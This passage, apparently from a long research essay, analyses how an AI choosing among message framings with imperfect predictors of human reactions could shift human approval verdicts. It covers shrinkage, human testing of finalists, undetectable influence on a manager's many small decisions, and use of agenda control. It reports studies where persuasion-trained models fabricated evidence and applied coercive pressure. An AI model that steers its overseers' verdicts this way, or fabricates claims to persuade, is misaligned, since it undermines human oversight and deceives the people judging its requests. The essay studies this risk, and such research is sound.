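If the 925 choices were independent, the margin of error would be 3.2 percentage points, so the true share of people preferring the trained model's pitch could be anywhere from 53.0% to 59.4%. The human gain over an even split could then be between half and 1.6 times the simulated gain. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, but 38 people made them, judging 49 pairs of pitches. If the share preferring the trained model's pitch varied from product to product with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would grow to 6.3 points, just enough to include an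 even split.

The human test covered only one of the study's tasks and one writing model. A second model, Qwen, had gained 0.5 points on sales with the same method and the same kind of simulated customers. When El and Zou replaced the customers' biographies with basic demographic profiles and repeated the training, Qwen's simulated gain rose to 7.8 points. The result depended heavily on how the researchers described the simulated customers, and no human test showed which figure was more accurate.

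Participants also saw both pitches side by side and said which would make them more likely to buy. A judge who reads only one version of a proposal can't make that comparison, so a 56% preference for one version doesn't mean it would raise approval by 6 points.

### Rewritten headlines that impressed only simulated readers

The results of *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) give less reason to rely on simulated readers. Feroz and Kunst took ten opinion headlines, with their short descriptions, from the left-leaning American news channel MSNBC and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make them more acceptable to conservatives without changing the facts. In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". In the second, it could rephrase whole sentences.

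Each experiment had 176 conservative participants, who saw a random mix of original and rewritten headlines. The researchers also used o3-mini to simulate readers with the same characteristics as the human participants. The table shows how much rewriting changed conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Rephrasing: people | Rephrasing: simulated |
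|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |

Milder words had no detectable effect on people, but the simulated readers responded clearly on every measure. Five other models that Feroz and Kunst tested made the same mistake. Rephrasing did affect people, but the simulated effects were again larger. On trust, the difference was small enough to be chance. More advanced models were not reliably better. In the second experiment, GPT-5 produced the largest overestimates on three of the four measures.

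The winner's curse can't explain these overestimates, because the researchers used one rewrite of each headline and did not select the ones with the best scores. The simulated readers were too responsive even to unselected text. Picking the highest-scoring rewrite from thousands would probably make the overestimate larger.

However, the simulated readers correctly predicted that rephrasing would work better than milder words. They predicted a difference of 0.23 points on trust, and the difference among people was 0.36. For the other two favorable ratings, the predicted differences were 0.23 and 0.24, and the human differences were 0.20 and 0.28. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants and took place three months apart. But it suggests that much of the error was common to both kinds of rewrite. That shared error would mainly mislead a searcher who compared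 a rewrite with the original.

The simulations were also wrong about which readers would respond. Three of the six models predicted that rephrasing would put off liberal readers, but real liberals found the rephrased headlines slightly more trustworthy. All six predicted larger effects on trust among people who identified strongly with their political side, but the human data showed no such pattern. An AI trying to persuade a politically mixed panel might therefore reject a framing that would have helped, or tailor its framing to the wrong members.

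### Changes in content as well as wording

These experiments tested persuasion in the broad sense, and none held the facts strictly fixed while comparing framings. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the conversation study, reports that the number of checkable claims best predicted larger persuasion gains. The reward model's choices fit this pattern, adding 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models and about 0.3 for the developer-trained models in the third experiment, where the persuasion gain was also smaller.

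The extra claims probably don't account for the whole gain. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from better wording, more relevant claims or better answers to a person's objections, and the experiment can't separate these.

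The sales pitches changed the facts more obviously. El and Zou told their models to stay true to the product descriptions, yet one trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the description did not mention silicone. Some of the trained models' advantage could come from making products sound better than they were.

The headline study came closest to testing framing alone, but many readers still thought the content had changed. When Feroz and Kunst showed the original and rewritten headlines side by side to other conservatives, they reported a change in factual claims in 24% of judgments after the word replacements and 38% after the rephrasing. One original headline called a policy "a license to discriminate", while the rephrased version said that it was "viewed as permitting discrimination", which attributes the criticism to unnamed people instead of asserting it.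 The word replacements kept closer to the original content, and their effect on trust was at most about 0.17 points on the seven-point scale, based on the 95% confidence interval.

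## How a searcher can recover the lost effect

A searcher can correct its forecast with almost no effort by adjusting the scores. To recover the persuasion lost to prediction error, it usually needs a more accurate predictor or tests on real people.

### Shrinking unreliable scores more

Shrinkage can improve the choice of framing as well as the forecast when some scores are less reliable than others. Berman and colleagues describe a version that shrinks each estimate according to its own reliability. In the running example, the searcher multiplies candidate k's score by

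σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_k²)

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the errors in that candidate's score.

In the earlier example, the searcher scored 90 conventional framings with errors of 2 points and 10 unusual ones with errors of 6 points. The factor is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, for the conventional framings and 4/(4 + 36), or 0.1, for the unusual ones. Multiplying by it lowers the best conventional score from 7.0 to 3.5 and the best unusual score from 9.7 to 1.0. The searcher now picks the conventional framing and gains about 3.5 points instead of about 1.

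To choose the right amount of shrinkage, the searcher needs a record of past errors. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, had such a record from 167 online experiments that Meta had repeated on new participants. Shrinking all the original results by a single rule cut their average error, measured against the repeat results, by 12%, but it shrank the largest effects too much. A hybrid rule that shrinks extreme results less cut the average error by 21%.

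The hybrid rule suits experiments with a known amount of sampling error, where an extreme result is probably at least partly real, but it could badly mislead a searcher with a poor predictor. In the running example, it would shrink a winning score of 10 points to 6.8, leading the searcher to forecast a successful vote, although such winners gain only 2.5 points on average. If the predictor's errors have heavy tails, extreme scores need more shrinkage than moderate ones, not less.

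Shrinkage also assumes that the searcher hasn't already picked among several scores for the same framing. Mudd and colleagues note that a company needs a further correction if it tests one change several times and counts only the successful tests. A searcher also needs one if it asks a simulated panel about each framing 20 times and keeps only the highest score.

### Averaging several predictors

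A searcher with several predictors can average their scores so that some of the errors cancel. Suppose that m predictors are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging the scores changes the variance of the errors from σ_E² to

σ_E² · (r + (1 − r)/m)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of predictors. Otherwise, the variance never falls below r·σ_E², however many predictors the searcher adds. The table shows the accuracy of the averaged score when each predictor has an accuracy of 0.5.

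| Correlation between errors (r) | 1 predictor | 4 predictors | 10 predictors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In a search of 10,000 candidates, four predictors with independent errors would raise the real gain from 3.9 to 5.8 points, enough to win the vote. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of predictors would raise it only to 4.2.

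Language models trained on similar text probably make many of the same mistakes. In Feroz and Kunst's headline study, all six models wrongly predicted that milder words would win conservatives over. Similarly, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues. Combining different kinds of predictors is more promising. For example, adding human forecasts to GPT-4's improved predictions of survey experiment results.

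### Fine-tuning on human responses

A searcher can train a better predictor on people's actual answers instead of averaging existing predictors. The largest collection of such data from social science experiments is SocSci210, which Kolluri and colleagues assembled from a US program that runs survey experiments on nationally representative samples. It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The model is given a participant's demographic details, the text they saw and the question, and learns to produce their answer.

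The researchers trained two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They measured how far answers would have to move along the response scale, on average, to turn the predicted distribution of answers into the real one. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a shorter distance means a more accurate prediction.

| Predictor | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
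| Llama 3 8B before training | 0.219 |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5 14B before training | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5 14B after training | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| People's own answers, resampled | 0.125 |

Training brought Llama's answers 30% closer to people's and Qwen's 26% closer. These figures slightly overstate the method's success, because before training both models did no better than answers spread evenly over the scale. Against GPT-4o, a stronger baseline, the trained Qwen model was 13% closer to people, which closed almost half the gap between GPT-4o and the resampled human answers.

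Predictions of individual answers became slightly worse, with Qwen's accuracy falling from 72.9% to 69.5%. A guess near the middle of the scale is rarely far from anyone's answer, so a model that always guesses there can score well on this measure while missing how much people differ. For a searcher who wants to sway a large panel, predicting the distribution of answers matters more than predicting each person's answer.

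The distance fell most, by 71% (from 0.219 to 0.063), when the researchers trained Llama on three-quarters of the conditions in a group of studies and tested it on the rest. A condition in these experiments is usually a version of the text that some participants saw, so a searcher that has tested some messages and wants to predict the effects of others has a similar task.

However, a model could achieve much of that by learning how people usually answer a study's questions, without learning how the conditions differ. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that this is roughly what happened. They think language models may already predict how a condition shifts answers but get the baseline wrong. Correcting the baseline wouldn't help a searcher rank the conditions.

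The study doesn't report the correlation between predicted and real effects, so we can't tell from it how much fine-tuning raises ρ. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model is better evidence that training on human responses can produce a useful ranking, because it made real conversations more persuasive. But they did not compare it with an untrained predictor. If fine-tuning raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 in the running example, the real gain from 10,000 candidates would rise from 3.9 to 4.6 points, still short of the 5-point margin.

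### Testing the finalists on people

A searcher can exceed the margin by using the predictor only to draw up a shortlist. For example, it could score 10,000 candidates with an accuracy of 0.5, show each of the 20 highest-scoring ones to 1,000 people who resemble the panel, and use the version with the highest measured approval.

1. **Gain from screening.** The finalists are the top 0.2% of candidates by score. On a bell curve, the top 0.2% average 3.17 standard deviations above the mean. Their true effects therefore average ρ · σ_T · 3.17 = 0.5 × 2 × 3.17 ≈ 3.2 points.
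2. **Differences among the finalists.** The score explains only a quarter of the variance in true effects, so finalists with similar scores still differ by 2 × √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.73 points. The small differences in their scores bring the standard deviation to about 1.75.
3. **Accuracy of the test.** When approval is near 50%, a result from 1,000 people has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.58 points. The correlation between measured and true effects among the finalists is 1.75/√(1.75² + 1.58²) ≈ 0.74.
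4. **Gain from the test.** The best of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the test adds 0.74 × 1.75 × 1.87 ≈ 2.4 points.

The total gain is about 5.6 points, which raises average approval to 50.6%, enough to win the vote. Screening alone gains 3.9 points and leaves approval at 48.9%. The chance that the chosen framing gains at least 5 points rises from about 26% to about two-thirds.

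Neither stage could do this alone. Testing 20 random framings on the same 20,000 people would gain only 2.9 points. Testing all 10,000 candidates on 1,000 people each would gain 6.0 points but require 10 million people. Using even a mediocre predictor to choose which framings to test avoids 99.8% of that testing and gains 0.4 points less.

The gain also depends on how the searcher divides its respondents. Testing 10 finalists on 2,000 people each gains about the same 5.6 points, but testing 100 finalists on 200 people each gains only 4.6, because the results are too noisy to tell the finalists apart.

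The running example favors the searcher, and testing on people does not make up for a small spread. The table gives the real gains in points for the low, middle and high cases that current evidence supports, again with 10,000 candidates, 20 finalists and 1,000 people per finalist.

| Case | Accuracy (ρ) | Spread (σ_T) | Screening only | Screening and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
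| Middle | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| High | 0.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

When framings differ by only 0.3 points, samples of 1,000 people can barely tell them apart.

The test helps most when the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example with such errors, choosing the highest score among 10,000 candidates gains only 0.3 points. The top 20 gain about 0.7 points on average, and testing them adds about 3, for a total of 3.7. A blind spot is harder to overcome. If all 20 finalists end with the same useless appeal to urgency, the test will show that they do worse than predicted, but the searcher can still choose only among those 20. A searcher could guard against this by including finalists of different kinds.

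### Fresh data for the final forecast

The test on people also has a winner's curse, because the searcher picks the highest of 20 noisy results. In the running example, the winner's measured approval averages 52.6%, 2 points above its true approval. Testing the winning version again on a new group of people removes this bias, even if the searcher doesn't know how large the earlier errors were.

But respondents reserved for the final measurement can't be used to choose the winner. If the searcher has 20,000 people and reserves half, it can test each finalist on only 500, and the real gain drops from 5.6 to 5.2 points, but it can then measure the winner's approval with a standard error of half a point.

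Cross-fitting can reduce this loss. The searcher uses each half of the respondents to choose a winner, measures that winner with the other half, and averages the two measurements. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, this gave the least biased estimates when the options were equal or differed modestly.

They also warn that removing bias can make an estimate so imprecise that a company can no longer tell whether a new version beats its existing one. The searcher has the same problem. If true approval is 50.6%, a sample of 1,000 new people has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too large to show whether the plan will pass. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 points would take about 28,000 people.

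The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed shows that political campaigns already test finished advertisements on people before choosing among them. An AI system could test its framings the same way wherever it can recruit people who resemble the judge or show different versions to its own users.

### How much more human data can help

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on what a searcher can gain from a given amount of human feedback. In their model, there is a large universe of possible responses, and the true values of these responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The searcher has the results of M comparisons, each showing which of two responses people prefer. Only some responses suit any particular prompt, and p is the probability that a given response does. For framings, p would be the share of previously compared texts that the searcher could use for the present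 proposal. The limit is

real gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the square of d, which in Gao and colleagues' formula is the distance from the language model's usual output. For a large search, K is about ln N − 1.

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments, the first of which concerns the amount of search. If the searcher chose without any information about the true values, the chosen response would be average. A standard inequality from information theory implies that a departure of size K from such a choice can raise the average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K). For 10,000 candidates in the running example, K is 8.2 and the limit is 8.1 points, slightly above the 7.7-point gain from a perfect predictor.

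The second argument concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The searcher knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The searcher therefore can't do better than the best of roughly 2pM draws from a bell curve. The expected value of that best draw is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where the 1 allows for choosing an average response instead.

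Because of the logarithm, additional comparisons raise the data ceiling far less than the first ones do. Suppose every compared response is usable, so p is 1. With a thousand comparisons, the ceiling is σ√(2 ln 2,001), or 3.9σ. With a million, it is σ√(2 ln 2,000,001), or 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling only about 1.4 times, from 7.8 to 10.8 points in the running example. The searcher would need about 8 trillion comparisons to double the ceiling it had with a thousand.

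More data helps most when little of it is relevant. If only one in a thousand of the framings compared suits the current proposal, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling from 3.0 to 7.8 points.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a searcher can achieve growth of the same form. Their method takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals the full ranking if people answer without error. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 framings, the best of which would gain about 6.7 points. The result implies that K should grow in line with ln(pM), so the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data. With fewer candidates, the searcher wastes information, and with more, it risks choosing a framing because of the predictor's errors.

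To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It compared pairs of answers to as many as 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each trained model picked the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 candidates. For every amount of training data, the researchers recorded the highest average gain at any search size.

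A curve based on √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these gains when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Curves based on M or √M fit much worse, so the diminishing returns are clear. The exact form is less certain, because a curve based on ln M often fit about as well. √(ln M) grows by a factor of only 1.4 across the range tested, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over such a narrow range.

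The law may not limit persuasion when a predictor can generalize, because the argument about data assumes that comparing some responses teaches the predictor nothing about the rest. If it learns from a few thousand comparisons that readers prefer short sentences and concrete examples, it can apply this to millions of framings nobody has compared. If a small number of such features determined the whole effect of a framing, the predictor could learn nearly all of them from a modest data set, and only the amount of search would limit the gain.

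The experiments show this happening. The test prompts were new, so none of the answers had appeared in a comparison. Under a strict reading of the theorem, the trained models should have gained nothing from choosing among those answers. They did gain, so they had learned something general. Their gains still grew slowly, but that is evidence about those particular models and that 70-billion-parameter judge. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

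### Models of one particular judge

So far, the judge has been a large panel, and only its average response has counted. When the judge is one person, that person's tastes also matter. Suppose a framing's general appeal explains only a quarter of the variation in one judge's responses to different framings. Then a perfect model of the average reader has an accuracy of only 0.5 for this judge, and a perfect model of the judge could double the real gain.

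An assistant that has worked with someone for years might know which arguments they accepted, which phrases they objected to and how much detail they read before deciding. Researchers have had less data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes models built from two-hour interviews, about 6,500 words per person, and proposes using survey panels that question the same people for years. It also cites a finding that giving ordinary chat models a description of a person did not improve predictions of individuals on a benchmark of human behavior.

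In the most thorough test, more personal data improved predictions only slightly. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. Then 1,784 people and their simulated twins answered new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for simulations given only 14 demographic facts. Average accuracy on the response scale was nearly the same, at 0.748 and 0.746. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern with personality questionnaires, where the answers of models given a person's writing mostly stayed close to population averages.

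These studies tested whether a model can tell people apart, but a searcher must predict which of several texts one person will prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked with four language models without knowing which was which. One had learned from that person's past ratings, another had learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and a third had received a written description of the person. The fourth was the original model.

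On a 100-point scale, people rated the model trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher than the original and the personalized model 5.8 points higher. About three-quarters of the personalized model's improvement therefore came from learning what people like in general. Both trained models wrote longer and more flattering replies, which raised ratings across the group and required no knowledge of the individual. The model with a written description did worse than the original, largely because its replies were shorter.

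Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four conversations. It picked the person's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time, so a better model of the judge could improve considerably on GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama used for the personalized chatbot are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

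Results on whether personalization makes messages more persuasive are mixed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it added only 0.43 points. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values beat generic ones, but also large studies that found little advantage over a strong generic prompt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both studies, appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a searcher with a mistaken model of the judge can do worse than one with no model. MIT News reports that Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting political messages by one attribute gave as much advantage as targeting by several.

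None of these studies gave an AI a long record of one person's verdicts. *PRISM-X* builds on about 46 original ratings per person, and a yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a rating. Suppose an assistant wants to learn whether one of two styles raises a manager's chance of approving a request by 5 percentage points. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the assistant needs about 800 verdicts on each style. A board that votes on a few proposals a year will never provide that many, but a manager who rules on 20 small requests a day would provide all 1,600 in 80 working days.

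## Whether the limit protects human verdicts

People who rely on human approval to keep an AI system in check might find the winner's curse reassuring. The argument for reassurance has four premises:

1. The searcher scores framings with an imperfect predictor.
2. Choosing the highest score favors framings with lucky errors.
3. The chosen framing therefore moves the verdict less than its score predicts.
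4. So a search cannot turn small framing effects into control of the verdict.

The first three hold in most realistic searches. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because it depends on the predictor's accuracy, the spread of true effects and the margin.

### Conditions for the first three premises

Premise 1 matters only if the errors differ between framings, since an error shared by all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. Premise 2 also requires framings close enough in persuasiveness for errors to change their order. If one framing is more persuasive than the rest by far more than a typical error, the AI will choose it regardless of the errors.

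Whether premise 3 holds depends on how the predictor scales its scores. Suppose it multiplies every score by a constant c, so that S = c·(T + E). The winner's score then averages c·σ_S·κ_N, where σ_S is the standard deviation of T + E, while its true effect still averages ρ²·σ_S·κ_N. The winner falls short on average only if c is greater than ρ². If the searcher shrinks its scores correctly, c equals ρ² and the winner does as well as predicted on average. Even without this correction, some winners do better than their scores, about one in nine when the accuracy is 0.9 and there are 100 candidates.

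A good record on ordinary data doesn't exempt a predictor from the curse. Bastani and colleagues examine four reasons that researchers give for trusting a model's estimate of the decisions it recommends:

- The model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on data it hasn't seen.
- The data come from random assignment.
- The type of model is flexible enough to represent the truth.
- One sample trains the model that chooses, and another trains the model that evaluates.

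They construct an example in which all four are true and the estimated gain can still be too high by any amount. The cause is regularization, a standard technique that pulls a model's estimates toward zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias can be small on past data but large for the decisions an optimizer selects.

### Why the fourth premise does not follow

On average, a search moves the verdict far enough if ρ·σ_T·κ_N is at least as large as the margin. This condition doesn't include the overstatement. The table compares, in points, two searchers with 100 candidates each.

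| | Accuracy (ρ) | Spread (σ_T) | Winner's score | Overstatement | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.15 |
| Searcher B | 0.6 | 1.35 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Both winning framings fall short of their predicted scores by 3.6 points, but B's moves the verdict 13 times as far as A's. With a margin of 1 point, B wins about 80% of the time and A almost never does.

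A choice can be useful even when the forecast of its benefits is badly wrong. Before publishing their criticism, Bastani and colleagues sent it to researchers whose predictive models had given unreliable estimates of large employment gains from matching refugees to cities. Bastani and colleagues report that one team responded by establishing gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

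### Close decisions

Even a small gain can decide a close vote. Suppose an AI presents 1,000 proposals that each need 50% approval, and their support under average wording is spread evenly from 30% to 70%. There are then about 25 proposals per percentage point of support, so each point of real gain adds about 25 approvals. With 10,000 candidate wordings per proposal, the low, middle and high cases that current evidence supports would add roughly 5, 40 and 115 approvals.

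A defender of the reassuring argument can reply that most verdicts aren't close. In the middle case, about 960 of the 1,000 outcomes stay the same, and plans that start far below the threshold would fail even with a perfect predictor.

This reply is weaker if the AI also decides what to propose and when. If the AI presented only proposals less than 2 points short of passing, the middle-case search would get almost 70% of them approved. But to pick those proposals, the AI would need to know their support to within a point or two, which takes a large poll for each one. So the risk is greatest when an AI has both good polling and some control over the agenda.

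### Many small decisions

When one person decides, there is no threshold for the average effect to cross, so a gain of 1.5 points means 1.5 more approvals per 100 requests. If the middle case applied to the manager who rules on 20 small requests a day, the AI would get about 25 extra approvals from 1,600 requests. If the manager normally approves about half, the total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20, so nobody could detect the influence from the count alone.

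Modest gains add up dependably only if the predictor makes new errors each time. A predictor that overrates a certain style will probably overrate it in every request. In the extreme case, where the same style wins every time and always has the same effect, the expected total is still 25 approvals, but the standard deviation is about 15, and there is a 5% chance that the AI loses approvals overall. A repeated error like this could reduce the gain to almost nothing in all 1,600 requests. The AI can correct such errors by learning from the verdicts, but only slowly.

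Gains might also accumulate if each message left the judge more sympathetic to the next. Experiments on political attitudes suggest that most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and several groups of people argued for British policies in text conversations. Among participants who gave their opinions again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 conversation experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

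But a decision can stay in effect after the person who made it changes their mind. If a manager approves an AI's request for money or access and later finds the request unconvincing, the AI may have already used what it was given.

### Better predictors and the ceiling on true effects

Predictors will probably improve, and some of the improvement may come from better models of how people change their minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with real ones over several rounds of conversation. Against a human reference score of 80 for human-likeness, language models with ordinary prompts scored 64, and a simulation that kept an explicit record of the listener's beliefs scored 81.

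Training with more varied simulated listeners can also make a model more persuasive. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained three small language models to persuade. Two of them changed listeners' beliefs more after practicing on a mixture of listener types than after practicing only on listeners who weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. Llama's average effect rose from 0.257 to 0.440 and Qwen's from 0.204 to 0.344, while Mistral's fell from 0.419 to 0.390. The listeners in this test were also simulated, so the result doesn't show that the gains would carry over to people.

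Even a perfect predictor cannot find a framing more persuasive than the best one available. In the middle case with 10,000 candidate framings, perfect prediction would raise the gain from 1.5 points to 3.9. Better predictors could therefore more than double the AI's influence, but many verdicts would still have margins too large for it to overcome.

The debating experiments offer some evidence of a ceiling. The AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had practiced against it and had seen what it would have written in their place. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, the difference disappeared (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 55 words and about 12 claims under the limits. Its advantage seems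 to come mostly from the volume of information, which a search over framings of fixed facts cannot increase. The human persuaders within each group also differed little in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

However, this evidence for a ceiling is weak. The restricted AI did not choose among thousands of replies, and averages over many conversations hide differences between individual texts. In the 2025 experiments, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. The paper mentions theories that predict hard psychological limits to persuasion, but the experiments did not find those limits.

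### Designing a framing instead of sampling many

A capable AI might not need thousands of candidates. It could work out what influences a particular judge and write one framing to suit.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used this approach to influence choices through rewards instead of words. They trained a neural network on the behavior of 484 people in a game where a player repeatedly picks one of two squares and learns whether the pick earned a reward. They then trained a second AI against this network to make players favor one square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. Its main tactic was to place the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square.

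In simulation, the network picked the target square 76.4% of the time. The 157 new human players picked it 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. About three-quarters of the predicted gain therefore appeared in human players. The researchers suggest that differences between the two groups of players may explain the shortfall.

Designing a framing is also subject to prediction error, because understanding people is a form of prediction. The AI in this experiment needed the right model of its players. When the researchers tried a strategy designed for a standard learning algorithm on their model of human players, it achieved only 58.1%. A designed framing may also be unlike anything in the predictor's training data, and errors can be largest in such cases. Still, the 20-point effect among people shows that an AI can influence them considerably with an imperfect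 model. The size of that effect doesn't indicate how much framing could influence people, since the AI controlled rewards over many turns and could react to each choice.

An AI also doesn't need a detailed understanding of someone to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 in a game where it had to win support for one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. Against a rational bot, o3 did very well when it could see what the bot knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. It still persuaded real people better than human persuaders did, though the advantage was statistically clear only when it could see the information about the other player. Moore and colleagues suggest that general rhetorical strategies can work without careful reasoning about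 the listener's mind. If the same appeals work on most people, an AI's poor model of a particular judge offers that judge limited protection.

### Less control does not mean a more reliable verdict

Prediction error reduces the AI's advantage, but it doesn't make the panel judge the plan on its merits. If the AI's predictor is useless, its choice of framing is arbitrary and it has no control over the verdict, but the verdict can still depend on the wording. For example, if 49% would approve under average wording and the spread across framings is 2 points, an arbitrary framing gets the plan past 50% about 31% of the time. With 100 candidate framings and a predictor whose accuracy is 0.5, the plan would pass about 80% of the time.

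A framing chosen partly because of a prediction error can also mislead the judge without benefiting the searcher. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, using a reward model to select replies made the open models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The inaccurate claims may not have helped persuade people. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points without making it more persuasive. Across the study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. If inaccuracy is a by-product of selecting for persuasion, some of the harm to the judge's understanding gives the searcher no additional control over the verdict.

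People may not notice when a persuader makes inaccurate claims. In the 2026 debating experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied which strategies a reward for changing beliefs encourages. They had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. A larger Qwen model played the juror and output its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from the rise in that probability.

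After 100 steps of training, the prosecutors were much more persuasive. Against a juror who started with a 10% probability of convicting, the average increase in that probability went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The prosecutors also used over 25% more different strategies per case that the researchers classed as misaligned, such as misrepresentation and coercive pressure. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

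To find out what the reward favored, Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 transcripts for 42 strategies, allowing for differences between cases, prompts and models. Misrepresentation, pressure to adopt a belief and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Logical appeals and anchoring, which the researchers classed as acceptable, were also associated with larger changes. The reward therefore did not favor only dishonest strategies, but it gave the model no reason to prefer honest ones when both worked.

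Some fabrication was unintentional. The models often failed to recognize their own invented claims as false, and they got worse at this during training. Teaching them to detect fabrications barely reduced their use of misaligned strategies. Adding a penalty to the reward reduced that use by about 55%, but the prosecutors then gained much less persuasiveness from training.

The juror in this study was an AI, and people may respond differently. False information was associated with larger effects on the AI juror, whereas fabrication didn't help persuade people in the 2025 experiments. The tasks differed too much for a firm comparison, but the contrast suggests how a simulated panel could fail. If the panel overrates invented evidence, the search will select it even though real judges don't find it more convincing. Holding the proposal's facts fixed would prevent this, but the search could still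 use coercive phrasing.

Presentation can also affect how well people judge advice offered in good faith. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, but none of the explanations made their decisions measurably more accurate. In exploratory analyses, reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

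The extremely persuasive explanations didn't clearly increase reliance, but people who read them took longer and were no more accurate. So even when readers resist a persuasive text, that isn't evidence that they judged well.

### An honest AI faces the same limit

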